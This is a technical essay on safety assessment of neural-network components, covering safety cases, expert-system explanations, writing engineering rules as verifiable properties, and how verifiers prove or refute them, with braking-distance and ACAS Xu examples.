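# Checking neural networks against engineering knowledge, and what explanations add to a safety assessment

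## Background: learned components, safety assessment and explanation facilities

A neural network is a mathematical function. Engineers choose its general form, and a training program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs agree well with recorded examples. A network that does a job inside a larger software system, such as estimating a braking distance or classifying a brain-wave recording, is called a learned component because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote.

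Engineers usually know a good deal about the task before training starts. For example, they know that a wetter runway never shortens the braking distance, that energy is conserved, and that a boiler must stay below a certain pressure. An assessor can check the trained network against this prior engineering knowledge (physical laws, limits, expected trends and operating rules). An assessor may also ask for an explanation, meaning an account of why the network produced a given output.

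### A network as a function

A network takes a list of numbers x, say a speed, a mass and a water depth, and returns one or more numbers. It does so in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero:

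h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Here W is a table of weights with one row for each unit in the layer, b is the list of biases, and h is the list of numbers passed to the next layer. Training determines the values of W and b.

A toy network with invented numbers shows what this allows. It estimates the braking distance in metres from the depth d of water on the runway in millimetres, using one layer of four units:

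f(d) = 1000 + 40·ReLU(d) − 100·ReLU(d − 6) + 200·ReLU(d − 7) − 100·ReLU(d − 8)

Suppose the true distance is 1,000 m plus 40 m for every millimetre of water, and the engineers test the network at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 mm. The network is exactly right at all six depths. But it gives 1,240 m at 6 mm and 1,180 m at 7 mm, so the predicted distance falls when there is more water. Beyond 10 mm its output continues in a straight line, reaching 1,800 m at 20 mm, a figure that no measurement supports.

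Denser testing would close the gap in a toy example with one input, but with ten inputs and ten test values for each, the grid already has ten billion points. It also becomes hard to tell whether a point lies between the training examples or beyond them. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues, 1997) therefore uses data density to make the distinction. Dense training examples constrain the function, but its behaviour is unconstrained and unreliable where examples are sparse, even in the middle of the data.

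Test accuracy is an average over the examples the developers had. Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, pointed out that a test set has to match real operation in density as well as coverage, or the measured error can differ significantly from the error in service. The cases that matter most for safety are also hard to obtain. Fischer (1997), in a second thesis with the same title, noted that recordings of a physical plant's failures may be scarce because operators have to keep the plant stable. The few that exist can look just like outliers, and Paven warned developers not to discard them for that reason.

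### What a safety assessment asks for

A hazard is a situation that could harm people, society or the environment. An aircraft still moving fast when the runway ends is a hazard. An estimate that is 100 m too short is not itself a hazard, but it can contribute to this one. A safety assessment examines whether the developers have found the system's hazards and made the risks acceptably low. Fischer lists the usual steps: set the safety requirements, identify hazards inside and outside the system, estimate how often each will occur, compare the risk with a criterion, show that it is as low as reasonably practicable, and find changes that would remove or reduce the remaining risk.

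A safety case documents the result of a safety assessment. Fischer quotes a description of it as a "clear, comprehensive, convincing and defensible argument" that an installation will be acceptably safe throughout its life. The required strength of the argument depends on the assurance level, which rises with the harm a failure could do. IEC 61508, an international standard that was still a draft when Paven wrote, defines four such levels, called safety integrity levels, and ties them to failure probabilities. A protective function that acts only on demand must fail less than once in ten demands at level 1, and less than once in ten thousand at level 4.

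Fischer tried to produce such a number for a network. For each possible input, the method calculates the probability that the true value lies past a failure boundary that the network's output has not crossed, and weights it by how often that input occurs. It then estimates the total by random sampling. Fischer concluded that this failure rate is better founded than the estimates made for traditional software. That seems too hopeful, because the calculation relies on error bars, the intervals of likely values around each output, and on a model of how often each input occurs. In a case study from the same research project, the error bars were unreliable on new data. An error that hardly affects average accuracy could greatly change a failure rate of one in ten thousand.

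A common way around the difficulty is to let the network advise and a person decide. The person may then become part of the safety function. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives one in ten as the typical assumption for how often an operator fails to take the correct action on demand, even in a well-designed system. The claim that a person will catch the network's mistakes therefore needs its own evidence. One reason people have wanted explanations is to make the operator more likely to act correctly.

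### How expert systems explained themselves

The idea that a program should give reasons for its output comes from expert systems, which hold a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford University program of the 1970s, diagnosed serious infections and recommended antibiotics. It had about 500 rules, according to *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026). A separate inference engine applied the rules by backward chaining. It started with a goal, such as identifying the organism, looked for rules whose conclusions would settle that goal, and then tried to establish each rule's conditions from other rules or the doctor's answers.

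Every step used a written rule, so the program could keep a record of its steps, and its explanation facility showed this record to the user. A doctor could ask why the program had posed a question and see its current goal and the rule it was trying to apply. The doctor could also ask how the program had reached a conclusion and see the chain of rules that led to it. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) treats both answers as views of one inference trace. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that users could type such questions in English.

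These explanations showed the rules the program had used, which was a great strength, but they left out a lot. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a MYCIN rule that links an infection in a patient living in California's San Joaquin Valley to a particular type of infection. The rule is presumably based on valley fever, a fungal disease that people catch from the soil there, but the program contained only the rule and could not show why it was correct. NEOMYCIN, a successor meant for teaching, added explicit problem-solving strategies to its explanations. Physicians never used MYCIN routinely.

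A readable trace did not settle the question of safety either, because an engineer could read every rule and still not know what hundreds of them would do together. Sally Johnson of NASA's Langley Research Center wrote in *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems* that life-critical uses of such systems would have to wait for a credible way to validate them.

With a network, the engineer does not even have the rules. The engineer can print the arithmetic. At 7 mm, the four units of the toy network give 7, 1, 0 and 0, and the sum is 1000 + 280 − 100 = 1180. This record is complete and faithful, but the −100 does not represent anything that anyone knew or decided about runways, and is there only because it helped the fit. Nabney and colleagues compared the program that trains a network to a compiler and the trained parameters to machine code, and judged the parameters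 considerably harder for people to interpret than ordinary source code.

### Early work on networks in safety-related systems

In *Safety critical neural computing*, presented at a meeting in London, Johnson, Hallam and Picton (1990) argued that conventional networks cannot contain prior knowledge or explain their output, so the human decision-maker's choice is often "take it or leave it". They thought it was worse that a network gives no sign when it is operating outside its range of competence. They proposed combining networks with knowledge-based systems, considered three fundamental ways of doing so, and suggested using the knowledge-based part's explanation facility to explain the neural part's output. Johnson and Picton (1993) discussed the scheme again in a journal paper, *Safety-critical neural computing*.

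Half of the complaint is now out of date. Within a few years, Nabney and colleagues were recommending that developers use prior information to structure and constrain the network, for example by favouring smooth functions during training. The proposal about explanations raises a problem that remains. If the reasons given for a network's output come from a separate set of rules, they may be sensible and still have little to do with how the network calculated it. MYCIN's traces avoided this problem because they showed the rules the system had used to reach its conclusion.

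The recommendation about prior information came out of a joint project between Aston University in Birmingham and Lloyd's Register, a company that has provided certification since 1760. Lloyd's Register wanted a method its software assessors could apply to networks. According to Paven's thesis, the motives included a potential new market and the company's liability if something it had certified went wrong. Paven argued that assessors can validate a network, even though it looks like a black box, if they treat it as a statistical model fitted to data.

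The guidelines that followed cover both process (whether the developers worked in a controlled way) and product (whether the network passes its tests and meets its specification). Under the version in Fischer's thesis, developers should show that prior knowledge is consistent with the collected data, reflect it in the model's design, and record where they used it so that an assessor can trace it. They must also test every design constraint that can be tested individually. This comes close to checking a network against engineering knowledge, though it still relies on a finite set of tests. Nabney and colleagues called a formal proof of correctness "in general impractical", for networks as for conventional software. Proving that a learned component is correct as a whole would require a complete specification, which such a component by its nature lacks, but proving that it obeys one stated rule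 requires much less.

The project tried the guidelines on two applications. Questar, from Oxford University and Oxford Instruments, scored brain-wave recordings for wakefulness at one-second intervals. It processed a night's data in ten seconds, compared with about an hour for manual analysis. The assessors called its testing commendably thorough, with 7,200 test samples and trials under clinical conditions. They also found that it tended to label unfamiliar data as "wakefulness", that the working system had no check for unfamiliar data, and that nobody knew how a different make of recorder would affect the results. The other application was a prototype in which a network would replace the look-up tables of an engine controller. Its developers had assumed a standard form of measurement noise without checking that assumption.

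From these cases, Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors should be able to validate a carefully developed network about as effectively as conventional software. The evidence is slight. It comes from two applications, one of them at an early stage and partly Aston's own work, and the lead engineers on both were among the best network developers in Britain. Nabney and colleagues concede that some of the guidelines rest on rules of thumb, which is undesirable where an application needs the highest integrity. The Questar case is perhaps more informative, because a well-tested product turned out to have a systematic fault on inputs unlike its data.

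In 2001 HSE published a review by Paulo Lisboa, *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks*. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, cite it as an extensive survey of the field, and add that networks in such applications had stayed in advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. They wanted to know what such an argument would have to contain. Their top goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe for a specified function in its safety-critical context. Four goals support it:

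- G2: the network has learned the right function, or a part of it whose hazards the developers have identified and dealt with.
- G3: its behaviour is predictable and repeatable. This matters most for a network that goes on learning in service, because new training must not spoil outputs that used to be correct.
- G4: it tolerates faults in its inputs, where a fault is any input outside the specified set. The network can detect and suppress such inputs or go to a safe state. Kurd and Kelly treat this goal as optional, depending on the application.
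- G5: it does not create hazardous outputs, whatever the state of the input. Limits on the output, or a monitor that watches it, might be enough here.

Assessors can therefore address G5 without examining the inside of the network, but G2 is harder. Kurd and Kelly distinguished methods that examine a network's individual neurons and weights from black-box methods, which vary the inputs and observe the outputs. They wrote that black-box methods "will not be enough to provide satisfactory arguments for G2". They hoped for network designs in which each parameter has a meaning, and for ways to extract rules from trained networks, but accepted that this could reduce performance, for instance if developers had to forbid learning after deployment.

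The goals are a sensible list of what can go wrong, but the paper leaves the detailed supporting arguments for later work and does not apply them to an actual network. Its case against black-box analysis is strongest against sampling, because however many inputs are tried, the network's behaviour on the rest remains unknown. The case is weaker against a method that uses the weights to prove something about every input in a region at once. For the toy network, an engineer can state the rule that more water never gives a shorter distance. A program can then work through the four units and either prove the rule or, as it would here, find a pair of depths that breaks it, such as 6 mm and 7 mm. The result does not depend on anyone's judgement of the output, but it covers only the stated rule.

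An explanation relies on a person to recognise a fault. It might show that, at 7 mm, the last millimetre of water lowered the estimate, but an engineer or a pilot would have to notice that this is absurd. No one needs to have written down the relevant rule beforehand, so an explanation can in principle reveal a fault that nobody had thought to look for. Its value as evidence depends on whether it matches what the network calculated and on how often the reader draws the right conclusion.

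## Writing engineering knowledge as a testable property

An engineer can agree that more water on the runway never gives a shorter braking distance, but a program cannot check that sentence as it stands. Someone has to decide which depths it covers, what else must stay the same, and how large a fall counts as a violation. Those decisions turn the sentence into a property, a precise statement of the form

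for all x in X: if Q(x), then R(f(x))

X is the operating domain, the conditions in which the developers intend the network to work, such as water depths from 0 to 10 mm. Q selects the inputs to which the rule applies, and R is the requirement their outputs must meet. *SMILE* (Francobaldi, 2026) extends this form to several inputs at once, so that Q can specify how two inputs differ and R can compare their outputs. A single counterexample, meaning an input or pair of inputs that meets Q while the output fails R, refutes the property.

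Most engineering rules about a network's behaviour fall into one of six kinds:

- Output limits: l ≤ f(x) ≤ u. A network that sets a drug dose must stay within the safe range.
- Monotonicity: if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and all other inputs are equal, then f(x′) ≥ f(x). At the same speed and weight, an aircraft needs at least as much distance to stop on a wet runway as on a dry one.
- Symmetry: f(π(x)) = f(x), where π rearranges the inputs. Exchanging the states of the left and right brakes leaves the stopping distance unchanged, at least in still air. Sometimes the output should change along with the input, and the rule becomes f(π(x)) = ρ(f(x)). If someone mirrors a photograph, for example, the box that a detector draws around a person should move to the mirrored position.
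- Bounded rate of change: if |x′ − x| ≤ δ, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε. A small error in the measured speed must not move the estimate by hundreds of metres.
- Balance or conservation: |x₁ − f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ τ. A separator in a chemical plant receives x₁ kilograms of liquid an hour, and a network predicts the flows f₁ and f₂ from its two outlets. In steady running they must add up to the feed, within a tolerance τ.
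- If–then operating rules: if Ax ≤ b, then Cf(x) ≤ d. In words, whenever the inputs satisfy one list of linear inequalities, the outputs must satisfy another. If another aircraft approaches from the right, the steering command must be to the left.

The balance rule departs slightly from the general form because its conclusion involves both an input and the outputs. Francobaldi leaves such properties to future work, although a linear balance like this one is easy to write for many tools. Differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rates of change, fit the form poorly and need other methods.

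Rules that demand exact equality need a tolerance, because a trained network will usually break them, typically by a margin far too small to matter. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows this with the rule that an output must not depend at all on a secret input. Symmetry and conservation rules need a tolerance for the same reason. Choosing it is an engineering decision, since every network will fail if the tolerance is very small, and a large one can let through the error that the rule was supposed to exclude.

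### Around one data point or over the whole domain

A local property applies near a particular data point, while a global one applies over the whole operating domain. In the toy braking network from the previous section, the estimate falls only between 6 and 7 mm, so checking a local property around a data point well outside that range would miss the fall.

Suppose the engineers set a local rule that adding up to half a millimetre of water must never shorten the estimate, and check it at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 mm. Each check covers every depth in the half-millimetre interval above its starting depth. The network passes all five because its estimate falls between 6 and 7 mm, outside those intervals. A check at 6 mm would have caught the fault, but the engineers would have needed some luck to choose that depth. The global rule compares every pair of depths from 0 to 10 mm, so the network violates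 it wherever the fault is.

Global properties support a stronger claim than local ones, but they are harder to check and often harder to write. For some tasks, engineers can write only local properties.

### Comparing two inputs with one network

Output limits and most if–then rules concern one input at a time. Monotonicity, symmetry and global limits on the rate of change compare two. Many verifiers, the programs that try to prove a property for every input in a region, accept only one network with linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. The engineer can get round this by building a larger network that contains f twice:

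F(x, x′) = f(x′) − f(x)

In each layer, the weight table of F has the original table W in its upper left and lower right corners and zeros everywhere else. The two copies therefore do not affect each other until the last step, which subtracts one output from the other.

For the toy network, F has two inputs, d and d′, and eight units. The engineer sets the conditions 0 ≤ d ≤ d′ ≤ 10 and asks whether F can be −1 m or lower. It can, because at d = 6 and d′ = 7, F is 1,180 − 1,240 = −60 m. If no such pair existed, a verifier could prove that extra water never shortens the estimate by a metre or more. Without the 1 m margin, two equal distances would count as a violation. *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), a doctoral thesis written with Airbus, adds a small margin for the same reason.

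Both copies of the network can share the inputs that must be equal, and Wurm does this for the secret-input rule. Vidot's network estimates an aircraft's braking distance from 15 inputs, ten of which describe the brakes. A joined network that compares two brake states at the same speed and weight therefore needs 25 inputs instead of 30.

Wurm shows that, for ReLU networks, checking monotonicity is in the same worst-case complexity class as checking output limits, so engineers don't need a new kind of verifier for it. This result concerns the hardest cases as networks grow. For any given network, the monotonicity check still doubles the number of units because it uses a second copy of the network.

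### Query formats and specification languages

VNN-LIB is a text format for putting such questions to a verifier. The network stays in a separate file, normally in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained networks. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input list and one output list, so engineers had to join the copies themselves. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that the verifier cannot reuse results about one copy when checking the other, and that the file it checks is no longer the file that runs in the product. The second objection should worry an assessor more, because an error in joining the copies could make a proof irrelevant to the deployed network.

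Version 2.0 lets the engineer declare the network twice and state that both declarations refer to the same file. Apart from a line giving the version, the question about the toy network looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  D real [1])
  (declare-output S real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  E real [1])
  (declare-output T real [1]))
(assert (>= D[0] 0.0))
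(assert (<= E[0] 10.0))
(assert (<= D[0] E[0]))
(assert (<= T[0] (- S[0] 1.0)))
```

D and E are the two depths, and S and T are the estimated distances. Each comparison sign stands before the two quantities it compares. The last line describes the violation, in which the estimated distance at the greater depth is at least 1 m shorter than at the lesser depth. The verifier looks for values that satisfy all four assertions, so "unsatisfiable" means that no such violation exists. It is easy to write the rule itself in the last line by mistake, but the verifier would then check only whether some values satisfy the rule.

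The word "real" lets the verifier assume that the network computes with exact arithmetic, although the deployed network rounds its numbers. Roy and colleagues included this option because many existing verifiers make that assumption, but they warn that the resulting proof may not hold for the deployed network.

The engineer's units also differ from the network's. Developers usually rescale inputs before training, so a depth of 7 mm might reach the network as 0.35. A reviewer who knows runways will struggle to check a rule written in rescaled values. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this mismatch the embedding gap. In the specification language Vehicle, the engineer writes the rule in units such as metres and includes the rescaling in the specification, as the car-controller example in *Vehicle* (2024) shows. A compiler then translates that single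 specification into a form for training, queries for a verifier, and statements for a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use Vehicle to derive a network's property from a hazard. A car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 units. A network receives the current reading x₀ and the previous one x₁, and returns a change in velocity. The car must never leave the road. The proof needs only this from the network:

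if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, then |f(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

A verifier proves that the trained network satisfies the formula, and a theorem prover shows that any controller satisfying it keeps the car on the road, however long the drive lasts. The figure 1.25 comes from working backwards from the edge of the road, so nobody would have found it by looking at driving data. The guarantee depends on how accurately the car and the wind are modelled, and the model in this example uses discrete steps for simplicity.

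### Partial properties and named hazards

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) raises the objection, for AI components in general, that anyone who could specify a component's behaviour completely could presumably program it instead of training it. If nobody can write the full specification for a neural network, there may seem to be little to verify.

Some aircraft functions do have a full specification, in the form of a physics model that the authorities have validated, so the objection does not always hold. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) explains that such models usually need too much memory and computing time to run on board. Airbus therefore wants a surrogate, a network that imitates the model but needs less of both. The engineers know what the surrogate should return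 because the physics model specifies it.

A property can be useful without being complete. If the network's estimate is too short, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. The property f(x) ≥ g(x), where g is the validated model, rules out that error for every x in the domain, to the extent that g is right. The property still allows overestimates, which are wasteful but do not create this hazard.

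Monotonicity is a weaker rule. A network that returns 1,000 m for every depth satisfies it, along with the symmetry and rate rules, yet is 400 m short at 10 mm. Monotonicity is useful when combined with tests. The toy network is exactly right at its six test depths, which are 2 mm apart. If its output also never fell with depth, its estimate at 7 mm could not be lower than the 1,240 m at 6 mm. The true distance at 7 mm cannot be higher than the 1,320 m at 8 mm, so the estimate could be at most 80 m short. The same argument works between every pair of neighbouring test depths, so six tests and a proof of monotonicity would limit the error at every depth from 0 to 10 mm. The toy network breaks the rule, however, and is 100 m short at 7 mm.

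This seems the right reply to the objection. The set of properties will always be incomplete, so the safety case has to list which hazards the properties cover and what other evidence covers the rest.

### A braking-distance estimator and a pedestrian detector

Even for Vidot's estimator, which suits this approach, the rule had to be made precise. The rule is that the estimated distance should increase when the state of the brakes deteriorates. Each of the aircraft's four brakes is in one of five modes, which a system expert ranked from best to worst: normal, altered, emergency, burst and released. One overall state counts as worse than another if no brake is in a better mode and at least one is in a worse mode.

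This leaves many pairs of states unordered. By this definition, an aircraft with one released brake and three normal ones is neither better nor worse than an aircraft with four altered brakes, so the property permits any pair of estimates for them. Vidot counts 225 combinations of the brake inputs and 10,800 ordered pairs to which the rule applies. The inputs record how many brakes are in each mode and how the two sides differ, but not which of the two brakes on a side is affected. Swapping those two brakes therefore cannot change the estimate, and this symmetry does not need to be verified.

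Writing a property for a pedestrian detector is much harder. The obvious rule is that if the image shows a pedestrian, the output must be "pedestrian". To write Q, the developers would have to define "shows a pedestrian" as a formula over millions of pixel values, which is the task they wanted the network to do. They also can't specify an expected trend for any single pixel, because a brighter pixel at row 200, for example, makes a pedestrian neither more nor less likely.

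The engineer can still write some properties. For a photograph that a person has labelled, the engineer can require that the detector still find the pedestrian when every pixel changes by up to 1%. This property is local, so it covers only small changes to that photograph. A different coat on the pedestrian would change the pixel values much more. The mirror rule is global and easy to write, because mirroring only rearranges pixels, but a detector that never finds anyone also satisfies it. The engineer can also limit the output by requiring the box to lie inside the image. Rules about heads and legs would need a way to locate those concepts inside the network.

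None of these rules out the most important hazard, a missed pedestrian. The requirement for that hazard has to be stated as a frequency. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives such a requirement for a similar component, a network that looks for "No Entry" signs in video from a taxiing aircraft and helps to warn the crew. The safety analysis sets a limit of 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights, which Pai halves to get a limit per sign, assuming an average of two signs per flight. The system bases its decision on 12 successive images. This number is determined by the taxiing speed, the braking performance, the pilot's reaction time of 3 seconds and the 85 m at which detection has to begin. Pai uses the limit per sign and the number of images to calculate the miss rate that the network may have on a single image.

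This requirement is precise and traces back to a hazard, but it is not a property in the sense used here, because it permits some failures and depends on how often each kind of image occurs. Engineers have to support it with representative test data and deal with the difficulties that involves. The reply to the objection therefore only partly succeeds for the pedestrian detector, because provable rules cover only the peripheral parts of its task and the main part needs statistical evidence.

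### When the rule is wrong

A verifier can prove that a network satisfies a rule even if the rule is false. It will also report a correct network as faulty if the network breaks a false rule. The knowledge behind a property therefore needs as much scrutiny as the network.

Most doubtful rules hold under some conditions. Francobaldi gives the example of a network that predicts how much longer a machine will last, on the assumption that the machine's condition can only deteriorate. This is reasonable until a mechanic replaces a worn part. The left–right brake symmetry fails in a crosswind, and the separator's outlets need not match its feed while a tank is filling. The runway rule may also fail in deep water. Water reduces grip, but deep standing water also pushes back against the wheels, so an engineer should ask a runway specialist whether the rule still holds at the greatest depths in the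 domain. A limit on the rate of change is wrong wherever the true quantity jumps, for example when a tyre bursts.

The engineer usually repairs the property by narrowing Q, for example by adding "between two services", "in still air" or "up to 3 mm". The narrower property is true, but the engineer needs other evidence for the rest of the domain.

A true rule can also be too strict as a pass-or-fail test. Vidot argues that demanding monotonicity over the whole domain is drastic, because forcing a network to comply may reduce accuracy that the aircraft also needs. The thesis proposes finding the regions where the network breaks the rule, measuring their size, and protecting the system there by other means. This is sensible if those means exist and the violations are mild. Size alone isn't enough to judge whether a region is safe to accept, since a very small region can contain the landings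 that matter most.

Sometimes the data and the rule disagree, and neither should be assumed correct. The engineer should first check for measurements near the counterexample. If there are none, as with the toy network between 6 and 8 mm, the data do not contradict the rule. The fall comes from the fit, and the engineer should correct the network.

If the measurements themselves show shorter distances on wetter runways, the engineer should check whether the other inputs stayed the same. Pilots may brake harder when they see water, or operators may send lighter aircraft to a wet runway. The records would then show a real trend that does not contradict the rule. Sensor error can also produce an apparent contradiction if it is larger than the difference in question. If the contradiction remains after these checks, and preferably after a controlled repeat of the measurement, the rule is wrong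 or its region is too wide. The engineer should then correct the property and record the reason before running the verifier again. Otherwise it will be hard to tell whether someone corrected the rule or loosened it until the network passed.

Rules that state what ought to happen are different, because data cannot refute them. If the records show operators running a boiler above its pressure limit, the limit still applies. Francobaldi makes the same point about hiring, where past decisions may reflect racism or sexism. A network that obeys a fairness rule will then match the recorded decisions less closely, and the engineer should accept the lower score because the rule was meant to change those decisions.

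## How a verifier proves or refutes a property

A verifier reports that a property holds for every input in the region, produces a counterexample, or stops without a result, usually because it runs out of time.

### A worked example

A small network with invented numbers estimates a braking distance from the aircraft's speed v and the runway's wetness w. The developers have rescaled both inputs to lie between 0 and 1:

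f(v, w) = ReLU(v + w) − 1.5·ReLU(w − 0.5)

At any fixed speed, f must never fall as w rises. Suppose a tester compares a completely dry runway (w = 0) with the wettest one (w = 1). The estimate rises from v to v + 0.25 at every speed, so the network passes this test.

A verifier can instead put limits on the slope, meaning the change in f per unit of w. The sum v + w is never negative in this domain, so the first unit passes it on unchanged and contributes a slope of 1. The second unit is off when w is below 0.5 and on when w is above it, so its slope is 0 or 1. After multiplication by −1.5, it contributes between −1.5 and 0. The total slope therefore lies between −0.5 and 1. This method, interval arithmetic, replaces each uncertain number with a lower and an upper limit and carries the limits through the calculation. Here the limits are correct but don't show whether the rule holds, because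 a slope of 1 would satisfy it and a slope of −0.5 would break it.

The verifier can now split the domain at w = 0.5. In the lower half, the second unit is always off and the slope is exactly 1, which proves the rule there for every speed. In the upper half, the slope is −0.5, so f falls as w increases. For example, the output drops from v + 0.45 at w = 0.6 to v + 0.3 at w = 0.9. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network on both inputs.

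If the engineers retrain the network and the weight of 1.5 becomes 0.8, the slope lies between 0.2 and 1 before any splitting. Because the lower limit is positive, the verifier has proved the rule for infinitely many inputs using only a few additions.

### Tighter limits from straight lines

Interval arithmetic takes little computation, but it ignores that the same w feeds both units. For the original network it puts the output between −0.75 and 2, while the true range is 0 to 1.5. In a network with many layers, this overestimate grows until the limits are too wide to be useful.

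Linear relaxation reduces the slack by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

For the second unit, z is w − 0.5 and lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the upper line is 0.5w. Putting this into f gives f ≥ v + 0.25w, which is never below 0. The lower line with α = 2/3 gives f ≤ v + 0.5, which is never above 1.5. Both limits are exact. With α = 0, the upper limit would have been looser, at 2. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the developers' description of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that adjusts its lines in small steps to tighten the limits.

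Relaxation works less well when the property compares two inputs. To check whether f can fall as w increases, the verifier takes two copies of the network, with w ≤ w′, and finds a lower bound on f(v, w′) − f(v, w). For the original network, the best lines of this kind give a bound of −0.375, while the true minimum is −0.25. For the retrained network, f never falls, but the bound is −0.2, which is too low to prove it. The slope calculation proved the same rule immediately, so how hard a property is to prove can depend on how the engineer states it.

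### Branch and bound

When the limits are not enough to prove or refute the property, the verifier uses a procedure called branch and bound. It splits the problem into parts, calculates new limits for each part and sets aside the parts it has settled. It stops if it finds a counterexample, and otherwise splits the remaining parts again.

The verifier has to split the two-copy question about the retrained network into three cases: both wetness values are below 0.5, both are above it, or one is on each side. Within each case, every unit stays either on or off, so the network is a linear formula and the verifier can compute its limits exactly. The lowest difference is 0 in all three cases, which proves the rule.

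A verifier can split an input range, or it can fix one unit as on or off. The two are equivalent in this example. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks.

The number of parts can double with every unit that is sometimes on and sometimes off. With 300 such units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good limits let the verifier rule out most of these combinations in large groups. It also never has to split a unit whose input keeps the same sign, like the first one in the example. ReluSplitter, a tool for building hard test problems, rewrites a network so that more of its units change state while its outputs stay the same. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

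### Exact encodings

Another approach is to hand the whole network to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming describes each ReLU with ordinary inequalities and a switch a, which must be 0 or 1. For a unit with input z and output y, the inequalities are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

These inequalities force y to equal z when a is 1 and to be zero when a is 0. A solver that minimises f(v, w′) − f(v, w) for the original network returns −0.25, at w = 0.5 and w′ = 1. This is the worst violation, which is more informative to the engineer than an arbitrary one. If a could take fractional values, the inequalities would allow any y up to 0.5w, the same upper line as before. Solvers usually start from this relaxation and then branch on the switches.

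Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases, where either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. The solver picks cases, checks whether the resulting linear inequalities have a solution, and backtracks when they don't. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, also records which combinations of choices led to a contradiction so that it can avoid repeating them. All these methods divide the network into linear pieces, and they differ mainly in how many pieces they can avoid examining.

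### Soundness, completeness and cost

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a complete one always proves or refutes the property if it has enough time. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete, as its failure on the first network showed. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if it can continue until it has fixed every unit, but a time limit removes that guarantee in practice.

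Some tools give up soundness for speed. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near the highest and lowest outputs it finds, and reports a property as proved if no output between those extremes would violate it. Its developer acknowledges that such a verdict is unsound, because the search may have missed a more extreme output.

Monotonicity over ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is always quick to check, but nobody knows a method that proves every true case without the time growing explosively on some networks. Wurm demonstrates the difficulty with a construction that starts from a logical formula. It turns the formula into a network g(z) whose output is 0 everywhere if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and reaches 1 somewhere if one does. It then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and computes

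ReLU(g(z) − t)

This output falls as t rises wherever g is positive, and stays at 0 if g is 0 everywhere. A fast general test for monotonicity would therefore also quickly determine whether a formula has a solution, which is the standard example of a hard problem.

Certifying robustness means proving that small changes to an input cannot change the network's classification. This problem belongs to the same complexity class, so the two checks are equally hard in the worst case. Wurm published this construction in 2026 but credits the ReLU result to earlier work on rules extracted from networks. Wurm also shows that checking monotonicity is at least as hard, and probably harder, for networks that use smooth S-shaped functions instead of ReLU.

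### ACAS Xu: from the network to the aircraft

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises remote pilots when to turn. It belongs to the ACAS X family, whose decision logic is a large table of scores. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) explain in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that such a table is hard to fit in the limited memory of avionics, and that a network can represent it in about a thousandth of the space.

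Researchers trained 45 prototype networks on an early version of the table. Each has 300 ReLU units, five inputs that describe the encounter and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The lowest score determines the advisory. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked the networks with Reluplex, an SMT solver that extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear inequalities, to handle ReLU units. One property required a strong right turn when the other aircraft approaches from the left. It holds if "strong right" scores lower than the other four advisories everywhere in the stated region, and a single input where it does not would refute the property.

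The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report, three tools settled all 186 queries about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and refuting 47. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

These proofs were a real advance, but Julian and Kochenderfer call the properties "only sanity checks". A right turn may be good advice at one moment, but a property about a single output doesn't cover the next advisory, how sharply the pilot turns or what the other aircraft does, all of which also affect whether the aircraft stay apart.

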